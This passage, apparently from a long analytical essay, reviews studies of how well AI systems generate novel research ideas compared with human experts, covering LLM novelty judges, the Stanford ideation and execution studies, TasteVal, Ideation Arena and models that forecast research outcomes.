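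One version of the instructions stated that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked the judge which was which. Another version left out the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. The second version lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. This inconsistency is a problem even if the human ideas weren't always better, because two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right.

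The same study found that judges can be useful. When Claude Opus 4.6 judged ideas one at a time as novel or not, it reached a macro-F1 of 80.5 on human ideas and 88.9 when the less novel ideas came from AI. This task was easier than RINoBench because it had only two answers and the human ideas came from the extremes of the conference's ratings. The obvious remedies for instability did little. More reasoning usually made no clear difference, and access to related papers helped only some judges. Two purpose-built novelty checkers did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt, by 8 to 29 points.

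One of the failures with related papers shows how a judge can switch between senses of novelty. A model first judged a combination of two concepts to be new, as the reviewers did. After seeing separate papers on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. The papers showed that the concepts were not new, but they were not evidence that anyone had combined them.

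This instability also affects comparisons between AI systems. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared the ideas of stronger and weaker models, changing the instructions reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and shifted the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 points. So when a developer reports that a new system has more novel ideas, the difference may come from the prompt.

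### When nobody reaches the top of the scale

Structural novelty is probably the most demanding of the four senses. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, looked for it in solutions to open-ended machine-learning problems. In their test, a model or a human expert designs experiments on a given problem, and a separate coding agent carries them out. The aim is to get the best score within 40 hours of computing time on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted the final submissions into four classes:

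| Class | Meaning | Share of human submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | Follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings | 20% |
| Composed | Puts published components together in a new combination, using each essentially as published | 72% |
| Modified | Changes the structure of at least one borrowed component | 8% |
| Invented | Has at least one structural component that doesn't exist in the literature | 0% |

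Jaffe and Sherburn labelled 540 submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, and none was Invented. The models might have tried inventions and dropped them, so Jaffe and Sherburn also labelled about 1,600 experiments from the most successful tenth of runs, including failed and rejected experiments. None of those was Invented either. Better runs tended to be less routine. Most submissions were Tuned in runs less than half as efficient as the expert baseline, and most were Composed in runs above that level. Modified submissions were rare until GPT-5.6 Sol, and no earlier model had more than one among its 30.

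The AI systems didn't submit anything Invented, but neither did the human experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The result therefore doesn't show that the systems are worse than the experts, or that they can't have really new ideas. Participants also had little reason to invent in this setting. With 40 hours of computing time and a score to improve, combining methods that already work is usually a sensible strategy.

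There were also only 24 human runs. If experts invented something in one run out of 20, there would still be a 29% chance of seeing no inventions in 24 runs. So experts could still be more inventive than models, even on these problems. The results are even weaker evidence of what either could do with a year and a free choice of problem.

The boundaries between the classes are also debatable. Chain-of-verification could count as Composed, because drafting, questioning and revising were all familiar steps, or as Modified, because hiding the draft from the model changes how the checking works. It might even count as Invented, if one treats the hidden draft as a separate component and no earlier method had one.

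A model, Fable 5.0, made these decisions. It could search the web and take up to 100 steps for each submission, but Jaffe and Sherburn don't report that people checked its labels. The models on RINoBench rarely gave the highest grade correctly, and Fable could have missed some inventions in the same way. But TasteVal's question is more factual, since a component either appears in earlier work or doesn't. A poor search would have made Fable more likely to call familiar components Invented, which it never did. A more plausible error is counting a vaguely similar component from earlier work as the same thing.

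## What it means to match an expert

An idea can be new and still be worse than what a competent researcher would propose. In the first controlled comparison of AI and expert ideas, Si and colleagues asked whether an AI system could produce "novel, expert-level ideas". Their study gives fairly good evidence that reviewers found the AI's ideas more novel than the experts'. Whether the AI's ideas were expert-level depends on which experts, and which of their ideas, the AI has to match.

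### How the 2024 comparison worked

The team recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Of these, 49 wrote one idea each and 79 reviewed ideas, with 24 doing both. Participants needed at least one paper at a major AI venue. Writers had ten days and received $300, and the five with the highest-scoring ideas received another $1,000.

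All the ideas were about prompting, which means changing a language model's instructions to get better results. Such projects need little computing power, which mattered because the team planned to have people carry out the ideas later. The ideas covered seven topics: social bias, coding, safety, multilingual tasks, factual accuracy, mathematics and uncertainty. Each writer chose a topic, and the team matched each human idea with an AI idea on the same topic, so neither side could gain by working on more exciting subjects. Both sides used the same template, and Si checked that rewriting the human proposals into a common style had preserved their content.

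The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024. For each topic, it worked as follows:

1. It collected up to 120 related papers and scored them for relevance.
2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas, of which about 5% remained after a program removed near-duplicates.
3. It expanded the remaining ideas into full proposals and dropped the few that failed a check for novelty or feasibility.
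4. It ranked the rest in a tournament, in which each proposal faced five opponents with similar records.

The tournament relied on Claude to pick the better of two proposals. To test this ability, the team rewrote 1,200 submissions to the ICLR conference as proposals and showed Claude pairs in which the conference had accepted one and rejected the other. Claude picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. However, the same ranker scored only 53.3% as the LLM judge of the study's own ideas. It may have been better at recognising the plans behind finished papers than at judging untested ideas.

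Reviewers scored three sets of 49 ideas. The first came from the human writers, the second contained the agent's top-ranked ideas, and the third contained ideas Si chose by hand from the agent's proposals. Only 17 ideas appeared in both AI sets, so Si's choices often differed from the ranker's. Each idea had two to four reviewers, who spent an average of 32 minutes on a review. Reviewers never saw their own ideas or ideas from their own institution.

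### The scores

These are the averages over all reviews, on scales from 1 to 10:

| Score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas chosen by Si |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

Si and colleagues tested the differences in three ways. The first test counted every review separately, which overstates the amount of data because reviews of the same idea are related. The second used one average score per idea. The third compared the scores each reviewer gave to the two kinds of idea, to allow for harsh and lenient reviewers. Among the 70 reviewers who saw both human ideas and the agent's top-ranked ideas, the AI ideas scored an average of 0.94 points higher on novelty.

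The AI's lead on novelty was statistically significant in all three tests, even after correction for multiple comparisons. Its lead on excitement was significant in the first and third. The human ideas and the agent's top-ranked ideas did not differ significantly in feasibility, expected effectiveness or overall score in any test. The ideas Si chose scored significantly higher overall than the human ideas in the first and third tests, and the difference narrowly missed significance in the second.

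To see how large the novelty lead is, one can divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The standard deviation was 1.79 for human ideas and 1.76 for AI ideas, or about 1.78 for the two combined:

(5.64 − 4.84) / 1.78 ≈ 0.45

If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a random review of an AI idea would give a higher novelty score than a random review of a human idea about 62% of the time. The difference is moderate, with a lot of overlap, but it falls at an important point on the scale, where 5 meant that an idea wasn't different enough from existing work for a new paper and 6 meant that it probably was.

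On the overall score, a 5 meant that an idea fell marginally below the standard of a major AI conference. Both the human ideas and the agent's top-ranked ideas averaged below 5, so the AI matched human ideas that reviewers would, on average, have rejected.

The tests also don't show that the two sets were equally good. With each idea's scores averaged into one, the AI ideas led by 0.14 points overall, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.36 to 0.64. For feasibility, the interval runs from about −0.79 to 0.33, so the AI ideas could have been noticeably harder to carry out. Si and colleagues acknowledge their study was too small to settle this.

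The AI's small overall lead is also a little surprising. Reviewers' overall scores were closely related to their novelty scores (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is perfect) and almost unrelated to feasibility (0.10). Novelty alone would predict an overall lead of about 0.6 points, but the lead was only 0.17. The written reviews suggest some reasons. Reviewers tended to find the human ideas more practical but less innovative. One wrote that an idea wouldn't be groundbreaking, "but it will probably work". They complained that AI proposals were vague about implementation, used unsuitable datasets or left out obvious comparisons. One AI proposal called for further training of a model with 176 billion parameters, which would take a lot of hardware.

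### How far the reviewers agreed

The reviewers who gave these scores often disagreed. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups, used one group's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other group's scores agreed. The two groups agreed 56.1% of the time. On the same measure, agreement was 66.0% in an experiment at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 and 71.9% for ICLR 2024 submissions about language models. Conference reviewers can see a project's results, which probably makes judging easier.

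Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, reanalysed the ratings of 98 of the ideas, leaving out the set that Si chose. When they split the reviewers in two, the halves' scores had a correlation of 0.26 for novelty and only 0.12 for feasibility. These halves often contained a single person. A standard adjustment, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates how well two full panels would have agreed on novelty:

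2 × 0.262 / (1 + 0.262) ≈ 0.42

With so few reviews per idea, the estimate is rough, and its 95% interval runs from 0.11 to 0.61.

Random disagreement between reviewers mostly makes a real difference harder to see, so low agreement is a weak objection to the novelty result. The disagreement tends to average out over 49 ideas, but it also widens the spread of scores, so the lead looks smaller relative to it. Averaging each idea's reviews before calculating the effect size raises it from 0.45 to about 0.57. If the adjusted correlation is right, removing the remaining noise would raise it to roughly 0.9.

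Disagreement among reviewers is a bigger problem for the scores that showed no significant difference, because noise could have obscured a real one. It also makes the score of any single idea unreliable. Averaging doesn't remove errors that reviewers share, such as when several of them don't know about the same earlier paper. Gupta and Pruthi traced one of this agent's proposals to such a paper.

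LLM judges seem to have improved since 2024. Yu and colleagues had three newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score the same 98 ideas. The models' average originality scores correlated with the experts' average novelty scores at 0.36 to 0.38, and at 0.39 when the models also saw related papers. This is close to the 0.42 estimated for a second panel of people, but that estimate is very uncertain, and Yu and colleagues had used the same ideas to develop the version with related papers. Si and colleagues also warned that an LLM judge can be more consistent than people because it relies on superficial features, in which case agreement with experts would be weak evidence of good judgement.

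### Which experts, and which of their ideas

Most of the writers were doctoral students. They had a median of 10 papers and 125 citations, and rated their familiarity with their topic at 3.7 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.5 hours on their ideas. In a survey afterwards, 37 of the 49 said they had thought of the idea on the spot, while the other 12 had it before the study. On average, the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of the ideas they had worked on.

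Si and colleagues conclude that the submitted ideas were probably about median for the people who wrote them. They could have been worse, since a doctoral student with an excellent idea has good reason to keep it for a paper instead of selling it for $300. But the writers compared their submissions with ideas they had considered worth pursuing, which is a higher standard than all the ideas they had ever had.

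Details like these matter because people who have little time or motivation are easier for an AI system to match. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks testers to state how much time people had, what resources they could use and how the testers motivated them. The Stanford team reported its deadline, its payments and the hours people spent, so readers can at least see how demanding its baseline was.

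The word "expert" can also mean different things. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* describes a scheme in which an AI system is "competent" if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert" at the 90th and "virtuoso" at the 99th. By that standard, matching the average writer in the Stanford study would be closer to competent than expert. Si and colleagues reasonably used "expert" in the more ordinary sense of a qualified researcher, but readers could easily take "expert-level" to mean more.

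Other studies set harder baselines. Jaffe and Sherburn had at least two experts attempt each problem in TasteVal and used the best attempt as the expert baseline. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI proposals with published papers, and the papers received higher average ratings in blind review. The Stanford team had planned a similar comparison. In July 2024 it generated and stored ideas on 23 topics to compare with papers that the EMNLP conference would release that October.

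| Baseline | What matching it would show |
|---|---|
| The median expert's typical idea | The AI is about as good as an ordinary qualified researcher on an ordinary day |
| The best expert's idea on the same problem | The AI is about as good as the strongest person in the group, which depends on how many people took part |
| An expert's best idea | The AI can produce something that a researcher might build a career on |
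| Published papers | The AI's ideas are about as good as those that survived experiments and peer review |

The Stanford study used roughly the first of these. The third would be the hardest to arrange, because it would require asking researchers to give away their best unpublished ideas or waiting years to find out which ideas were best.

A fair baseline also depends on the conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people and AI systems the same instructions and access to tools. It also proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. That sample would be of little use here, since most of those adults couldn't write a plausible machine-learning proposal. In the Stanford study, the people and the AI had the same instructions but not the same number of attempts. People also reject ideas before settling on one, but surely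 not thousands in 5.5 hours.

Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. A laboratory deciding whether to use the agent cares about the ideas it delivers and what they cost. Someone asking whether the agent is as good as a person, idea for idea, would want to give both the same number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues recommend that studies report how much effort went into generating and selecting ideas on each side. Here, the agent may have gained less from its extra attempts than their number suggests, because its ranker was poor at predicting which ideas reviewers would like.

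### Averages can hide the best ideas

Even a perfect comparison of averages would leave out much of what matters in research. A scientist can ignore a hundred mediocre ideas, but one exceptional idea can occupy a field for years. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) make this point about product design in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*. They argue that most organisations would prefer one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones to 100 merely good ideas, whereas a factory would prefer 100 good units to one exceptional unit and 99 it has to scrap.

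On their account, the quality of the idea a group ends up with depends on the average quality of the group's ideas, how many it has, how much they vary, and how well the group recognises the good ones. Comparing averages measures only the first of these.

A simple example shows how much variation can matter. Suppose that two sources produce ideas of the same average quality, and that quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 for the first source and 1.5 for the second. If an idea has to be 3 units above the average to be a breakthrough, that is 3 standard deviations above the average for the first source but only 2 for the second.

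| | First source | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share of ideas that are breakthroughs | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| Chance of at least one in 100 ideas | 13% | 90% |

The second source produces about 17 times as many breakthroughs, although a study of average quality would show no difference between the two. If the second source's average fell by half a unit, it would look worse in such a study, but about 1% of its ideas would still be breakthroughs, more than seven times the first source's share. The first source could make up for its lack of variety by producing more ideas, but it would need about 1,700 to have the same 90% chance of a breakthrough.

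The quality of real ideas may not follow a bell curve, and the example could favour either humans or AI. If AI ideas vary less in quality than human ones, an AI that matches the human average would still have a serious weakness. If they vary more, the AI could be more useful than its average suggests, as long as someone can find the good ideas.

We can't tell from the Stanford data which is true. Overall scores varied slightly more among the agent's top-ranked ideas than among human ideas (a standard deviation of 1.34, against 1.16), and the agent's best idea averaged 7.5, compared with 6.67 for the best human idea. But each idea had only two to four reviewers, so the highest-scoring idea may just have had generous ones. No idea in any set reached an overall average of 8, the score for an idea in the top half of those published on its topic at major conferences. With only 49 ideas per set,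 the study was unlikely to find many exceptional ones.

The evidence is better for the last of the four factors, recognising good ideas. The AI ideas that Si chose averaged 5.34 overall, compared with 4.85 for those that the agent ranked highest. This suggests that the agent had better ideas available than the ones it picked. It also complicates the case for autonomous research, because the most successful set of AI ideas needed a person to select it. People aren't necessarily good at this either. Girotra and colleagues tested two kinds of human group, and both were weak at judging the quality of their own ideas.

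### Newer models, compared with one another

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now more than two years old. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent and much larger set of expert judgements. It covers 14 language models and five research agents, with each agent run on both GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2. In total, 105 computer scientists made more than 6,000 comparisons between pairs of proposals, without knowing which system had written which.

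Each task began with a published paper that the systems didn't see. The systems received the titles and abstracts of the works that paper cited, and had to find a gap and propose a new method. Chen and colleagues instructed them to use only this material and turned off the agents' searches. An expert in the area then chose the better of two proposals, or called them tied or both bad. The experts judged overall quality by which idea they would rather invest time and resources in. They also compared the proposals on novelty, feasibility, significance and specificity.

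Chen and colleagues turned these choices into Elo ratings, which chess players use to rank one another. Each system has a strength, s, and the chance that system i beats system j depends only on the difference:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

They chose the strengths that best fit the experts' votes and converted them to the chess rating scale, on which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Some of the ratings are below.

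| System | Overall | Novelty | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1294 | 1209 | 1181 |
| AI-Researcher (an agent) with DeepSeek V3.2 | 1277 | 1203 | 1168 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 1221 | 1141 | 1160 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 alone | 1100 | 1082 | 1074 |
| GPT-4o alone | 830 | 881 | 925 |
| MOOSE-Chem (an agent) with GPT-4o | 675 | 729 | 774 |

GPT-5.1's overall lead over GPT-4o implies that experts would prefer its proposal about 94% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. Progress between these two OpenAI models was therefore large, at least as judged by experts reading proposals. In small pilots in biology and physics, with four experts each, GPT-5.1 ranked first and GPT-4o last among the four systems compared.

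Adding the agent AI-Researcher, which develops several directions before choosing one, raised DeepSeek V3.2's rating by 177 points but used nearly seven times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The other four agents did worse than DeepSeek V3.2 alone. That may be partly because they had lost their search tools, so the ratings don't fairly measure how well the agents work as designed.

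Experts may also have been rewarding detail. Highly rated systems wrote fuller proposals, with formulas and concrete experiments, and ratings for overall quality were especially close to those for specificity. Among systems of similar strength, experts preferred the longer proposal 55.8% of the time on overall quality and 52.8% on novelty. Length may also have mattered in the Stanford study, where AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and human ones 902. But length had only a small effect on novelty ratings in the Arena, so it probably doesn't explain much of the AI's lead on novelty in 2024.

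It is hard to tell how much the Arena's experts agreed. Chen and colleagues report that pairs of experts agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, much like the Stanford reviewers. They also report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. An alpha that high would normally go with a much higher percentage. The best LLM judge, Gemini 3 Pro, matched the experts' votes 72.56% of the time. If experts shared one standard and made independent errors, a pair who agreed 56.8% of the time would each match that standard only about 68% of the time. Even a judge that always applied the standard correctly should then have matched their votes less often than Gemini did. The 56.8% figure may therefore understate the experts' agreement. The overall ranking looks more secure, since it barely changed when Chen and colleagues repeatedly dropped half the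 experts.

The Arena included no human ideas, so it can't show whether any system matches an expert. Its ratings only compare systems with each other, so adding 500 points to every system would leave all the predictions unchanged. The verdict "both bad" gives a little information about absolute quality. It came up in an average of 0.4% of comparisons for the six highest-rated systems and 4.5% for the six lowest. But an idea can avoid that verdict and still fall well short of what a good researcher would pursue.

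Newer models may now beat human experts, but the two studies don't establish that. A model from 2024 roughly matched human ideas overall, and newer models easily beat GPT-4o, another model from 2024. However, the studies used different models, tasks and ways of generating ideas, and the Arena's experts had to judge novelty without searching for earlier work. The simplest way to find out would be to give researchers the same reading lists as the models and enter their proposals in the Arena.

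## Whether an idea can be judged before it is carried out

The reviewers in the 2024 comparison scored plans for experiments that nobody had run. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues had researchers carry out some of those plans, and the AI ideas lost their lead once there were results. The ideation-execution gap is the change in an idea's review scores between the proposal and the finished project, and it was much larger for the AI ideas than for the human ones.

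### From proposal to finished project

Of the 66 researchers who started, 43 finished, carrying out 19 human ideas and 24 AI ideas. Each researcher chose some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They had three months and spent an average of 103 hours. They could change the details of the experiments, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method, and the Stanford team checked every change. They submitted their code and a paper of at least four pages.

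A group of 58 experts then wrote 181 blind reviews, four or five for each project. They spent an average of 53 minutes on each review, compared with 32 minutes for the proposals. The scales were similar, except that reviewers now scored how well a method had worked instead of how well they expected it to work. They also rated how closely each project followed the original idea and how good the code was. The averages for human and AI ideas were almost identical on both, so careless implementation is unlikely to explain why the AI ideas did badly.

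These are the average scores before and after execution, counting each idea once:

| Score | Human ideas | Change | AI ideas | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 |

The AI ideas started significantly ahead of the human ideas on all four scores, but they fell significantly further and finished behind on all four.

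However, the human ideas' final lead is not statistically significant on any score when each idea counts once. In a less strict test that counts every review separately, the lead is significant for excitement, effectiveness and the overall score. The study therefore gives good evidence that reviewers overrated the AI ideas relative to the human ones when they judged proposals, but only weak evidence that the human ideas were better.

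Neither group scored well. An overall score of 4 meant a paper wasn't good enough for a major AI conference, and 3 meant a clear rejection. Thane, an online commenter, argues that the human writers were a weak baseline because they had no chance to improve their ideas by trying them out, and that matching them would be little evidence of an ability to innovate.

### Why the AI ideas fell further

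Part of the explanation is that reviewers of proposals often assumed the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea for reducing bias, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". A reviewer who scores an idea this way ignores the chance that it will fail and how much that would matter, which favours ambitious ideas over safe ones. But that can't be the whole explanation, because reviewers also misjudged which ideas would work. When they scored expected effectiveness directly, they gave the AI ideas 6.00 and the human ideas 4.83.

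Reviewers relied heavily on results once they had them. One gave a low score to an AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" because it did little better than prompting the model to show empathy. Reviewers also noticed problems that earlier reviewers had rarely mentioned, such as weak baselines (the existing methods that a new one has to beat), missing analysis and heavy computing requirements. The earlier reviewers could in principle have spotted many of these in the proposals, but the lack of a suitable baseline is easier to overlook before there are results to compare.

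The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because poor results don't make an idea less new. Reviewers may have recognised familiar techniques more easily once they could see the working method. They could also count papers published up to December 2024 as existing work, while the earlier reviewers could count them only up to July 2024, though this applied to human ideas too. Reviewers disappointed by an idea's effectiveness may also have marked down its novelty. Ideas whose effectiveness scores fell further tended to lose more on novelty, with a moderate correlation of 0.43.

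Six of the AI ideas also lost part of their appeal during execution, when the researchers replaced planned human evaluations with automatic ones to save time and money. No human idea was changed in this way. One of the six, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", had impressed a reviewer because it included an analysis with native speakers, and a later reviewer criticised the finished project for having no manual evaluation. When Si and colleagues left out all six, the remaining AI ideas had fallen by 2.01 points overall, slightly more than the full set, so the replacements don't explain the gap.

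Other changes probably helped the AI ideas. Researchers made 18 dataset changes to the 24 AI ideas and 11 to the 19 human ideas. One AI proposal called for data that didn't exist. Thane suggests that choosing good repairs takes research judgement, which human authors could have supplied themselves but the AI might not have. If so, the final scores may overestimate what the AI could have achieved alone.

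A human idea about "unlearning" shows how much a permitted change can affect the results. The proposal used several copies of a language model to spot risky questions and deflect them, so that the model would behave as though it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. Lower scores on a multiple-choice test of that knowledge were better. On cybersecurity questions, a plain version of the method reduced the model's accuracy from 49.5% to 31.7%. The researcher then used software to refine the instructions, which the proposal hadn't included, and accuracy fell to 24.6%, about the level of guessing. This addition kept the core method the same but accounted for over a quarter of the total improvement.

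### Other possible explanations

The 23 people who dropped out may have skewed the comparison, because their ideas may have differed from those of the people who stayed. Si and colleagues report that one left because the idea was too vague and the others left for personal reasons, but they don't report how many had AI ideas. If the 66 researchers began with 33 ideas of each kind, the missing projects would be 14 human ideas and nine AI ideas. For the average fall in overall score to be the same for both kinds, the missing human ideas would have had to fall by about 2.5 points while the missing AI ideas didn't fall at all. That seems unlikely, particularly since people are more likely to abandon a project that is going badly, whether the idea came from a person or an AI.

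The small sample also left some differences between the two groups of researchers. Those given AI ideas worked on them for an average of 94 hours, compared with 113 hours for those given human ideas, and this may have hurt the AI ideas. But the researchers with AI ideas had also published more (a median of 11 papers, against 5) and knew their topics slightly better. With only 43 projects, a few unusually good or bad researchers could have shifted the final averages. The differences between the falls for AI and human ideas are significant even in this sample, but their exact size is uncertain.

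Regression to the mean is a subtler possibility. Review scores are partly luck, so ideas that score unusually well once tend to score lower the next time, even if nothing about them has changed. If both rounds of scores have the same average and spread, then:

expected fall = (1 − r) × (first score − average first score in the pool)

Here r is the correlation between the two rounds. If r is 1, the scores don't fall, and if r is 0, they fall to the average.

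This would be a serious problem if the team had picked the proposals with the highest reviewer scores, but it assigned ideas at random, so there was no general reason to expect scores to fall. By chance, though, the AI ideas in the follow-up had higher first scores than the pool of ideas the agent ranked highest in Si and colleagues' 2024 study (5.38 overall, against 4.83). The human ideas had slightly lower scores than their pool (4.60, against 4.69).

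Even if r were 0, the formula would predict a fall of only 0.55 points for the AI ideas, compared with the actual 1.98. But it would also predict a rise of 0.09 for the human ideas, so regression could explain up to 0.64 of the 1.35-point difference between the two falls. For excitement, it could explain up to 0.63 of the 1.84-point difference. Luck in which ideas were drawn may therefore have exaggerated the difference considerably, but can't explain all of it.

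These figures also depend on which pool the ideas came from. The follow-up doesn't specify whether the team used the agent's top-ranked ideas, the ones Si chose by hand, or both. Si's choices averaged 5.32 overall in the first round, so if the executed ideas came from that set, regression would explain only about 0.15 points of the difference.

Random assignment doesn't protect against a flaw that the agent's ranker shared with the reviewers. Suppose both gave high scores to unusual combinations of concepts, whether or not they were likely to work. The ranker would have selected many such ideas for the AI pool, new reviewers would have overrated them, and their scores would have fallen after execution. The ranker hadn't selected the human ideas, so their scores wouldn't have fallen as far.

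The ranker probably wasn't the main cause, because it was poor at predicting which proposals the reviewers would like. But the language model could have produced appealing but weak ideas without any selection, by imitating promising proposals. If it did, the gap is real, and proposal reviews are misleading because they reward something that AI systems can imitate more easily than quality.

The result may not hold in other fields or for newer models. All the ideas were about prompting, where ideas are easy to test but a model's response is hard to predict. Experts might predict results more accurately in a field with better theory. The AI ideas also came from a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Experts clearly prefer the proposals of newer models, but these are still judgements of proposals, so they don't establish whether the gap has closed or whether newer models are only better at making their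 ideas sound good.

### Forecasting results from a description

Proposal reviewers have to judge several things at once, including how important a success would be. A narrower task is to predict from descriptions which of two methods will work better, and that prediction can be checked once someone has run both. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods from AI conference papers that had compared them directly. A pair might be two ways of getting a language model to break its safety rules. Each comparison used at least three tests, and the winner was the method that did better on most of them.

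Language models wrote descriptions of the methods without the results, and student annotators checked the 1,585 pairs of methods in the test set. Each pair included at least one method published after the training data of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, ended. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it an agent that searched for and summarised earlier papers. They also recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics, to predict the results of 45 pairs.

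| Forecaster | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with search, not fine-tuned | 1,585 | 51.4% |
| Fine-tuned system | 1,585 | 77.0% |
| Majority vote of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuned system | 45 | 64.4% |

The 77% figure is fairly strong evidence that descriptions contain information about which methods will work. A model's answer counted as wrong if it changed when the two descriptions swapped places. Random guessing each time would therefore score 25%, although a forecaster with a consistent but uninformed preference would score about 50%.

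The comparison with experts is weaker, partly because it covers only 45 pairs. The system got 29 right and the experts' majority vote got 22. Allowing for sampling error, the system's accuracy could be roughly 50% to 77% and the experts' roughly 35% to 63%. The experts also spent only nine minutes on each prediction, and someone planning to spend months on a project would presumably think for longer. Still, specialists did no better than chance on topics they knew, which is a bad sign for proposal review.

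The system could also have been relying on superficial clues. Wen and colleagues tested this by having a language model suggest features that might bias the system's choices, such as a more specialised method, and then checking the system's accuracy when those features pointed to the wrong answer. Across 289 features, its accuracy averaged 81.3% when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't. The system therefore probably used some of these clues, or others related to them, but they don't account for most of its success.

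Its most relevant test used unpublished projects by researchers who had carried out ideas from the 2024 study. The system predicted whether each new method would beat its baseline and was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Sampling error gives a range of about 47% to 78%, which includes chance. Always picking the new method, or always picking the baseline, might also have done about as well, depending on how often the new methods won. The result is encouraging for automatic filtering of AI ideas, but it doesn't establish that the system can do it.

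A successor, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), narrows the task to predicting which of two ideas will score higher on a particular benchmark. It uses 11,488 pairs built from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores. After training, a small model with 8 billion parameters was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. Again, a model had to give the same answer when the order of the two ideas was swapped.

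These pairs are a less convincing test of forecasting. The test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, so the model didn't have to predict the results of later research. The methods on a leaderboard also come from different papers and can differ in ways unrelated to the idea, such as the size of the underlying model. One version of the trained model sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea more recent, although the descriptions had no dates. Recency is a reasonable clue on a leaderboard, where scores tend to improve over time, but it wouldn't help a laboratory choose between two new proposals.

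Mule and colleagues also tested the models on 705 pairs from papers published in 2024 or later, in areas outside language processing such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules. Every model scored below 50%. The best of the trained versions scored 49.1% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%, so the special training gave little advantage over a stronger general model. The same trained version scored 67.5% on the pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected. The training therefore transfers to some new material, but not reliably to other fields.

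Researchers have tried similar forecasts outside AI. *Predictive Credit* (2026) describes BrainBench, a test of predicting neuroscience findings. Wen and colleagues explain that the forecaster sees a real abstract and a copy with altered results, and has to pick the real one. This is easier than comparing two separately written ideas, and even a small fine-tuned model gets more than 80% right. A high score could come partly from noticing which result fits the rest of the abstract.

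These tests also differ from the review of proposals because they all use descriptions taken from finished papers, and published methods have usually changed in response to experiments. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) compared 26 ideas that researchers had carried out with rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who saw only the text preferred the untested version in ten cases, and access to related papers didn't prevent this. Some of those untested versions might have been better. But a reader has little chance of seeing why a change matters if only experiments revealed the reason for it.

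### How much proposal scores predict

In the execution study, Si and colleagues also found almost no relationship between a proposal's overall score and the score of the finished project. The correlation was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas. For excitement about AI ideas it was −0.32, so the more exciting proposals tended to become less exciting projects, although with 24 ideas a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

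Because the samples are small, the correlations between proposal and project scores are uncertain. For overall scores, the 95% range is about −0.48 to 0.32 for AI ideas and −0.32 to 0.57 for human ideas, so reviewers could have had some useful foresight that the study did not detect. Disagreement between reviewers also limits how high any correlation can be. If two full panels' novelty scores for the same proposals would correlate at about 0.42, as the reanalysis of the 2024 ratings suggests, then even perfectly accurate scores for the finished projects should correlate with one panel's proposal scores at no more than about 0.65 (the square root of 0.42).

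Experts may therefore have some ability to judge ideas in advance, despite the low correlations. But the scores in this study were a poor guide to which projects would turn out well, which is a problem for anyone using a few blind reviews to choose between proposals. For the argument that ideation is a litmus test, this mainly weakens the premise that expert scores of proposals measure the quality of ideas. The premise that people can assess ideas before execution is better supported, since the fine-tuned forecaster got useful information from descriptions alone.

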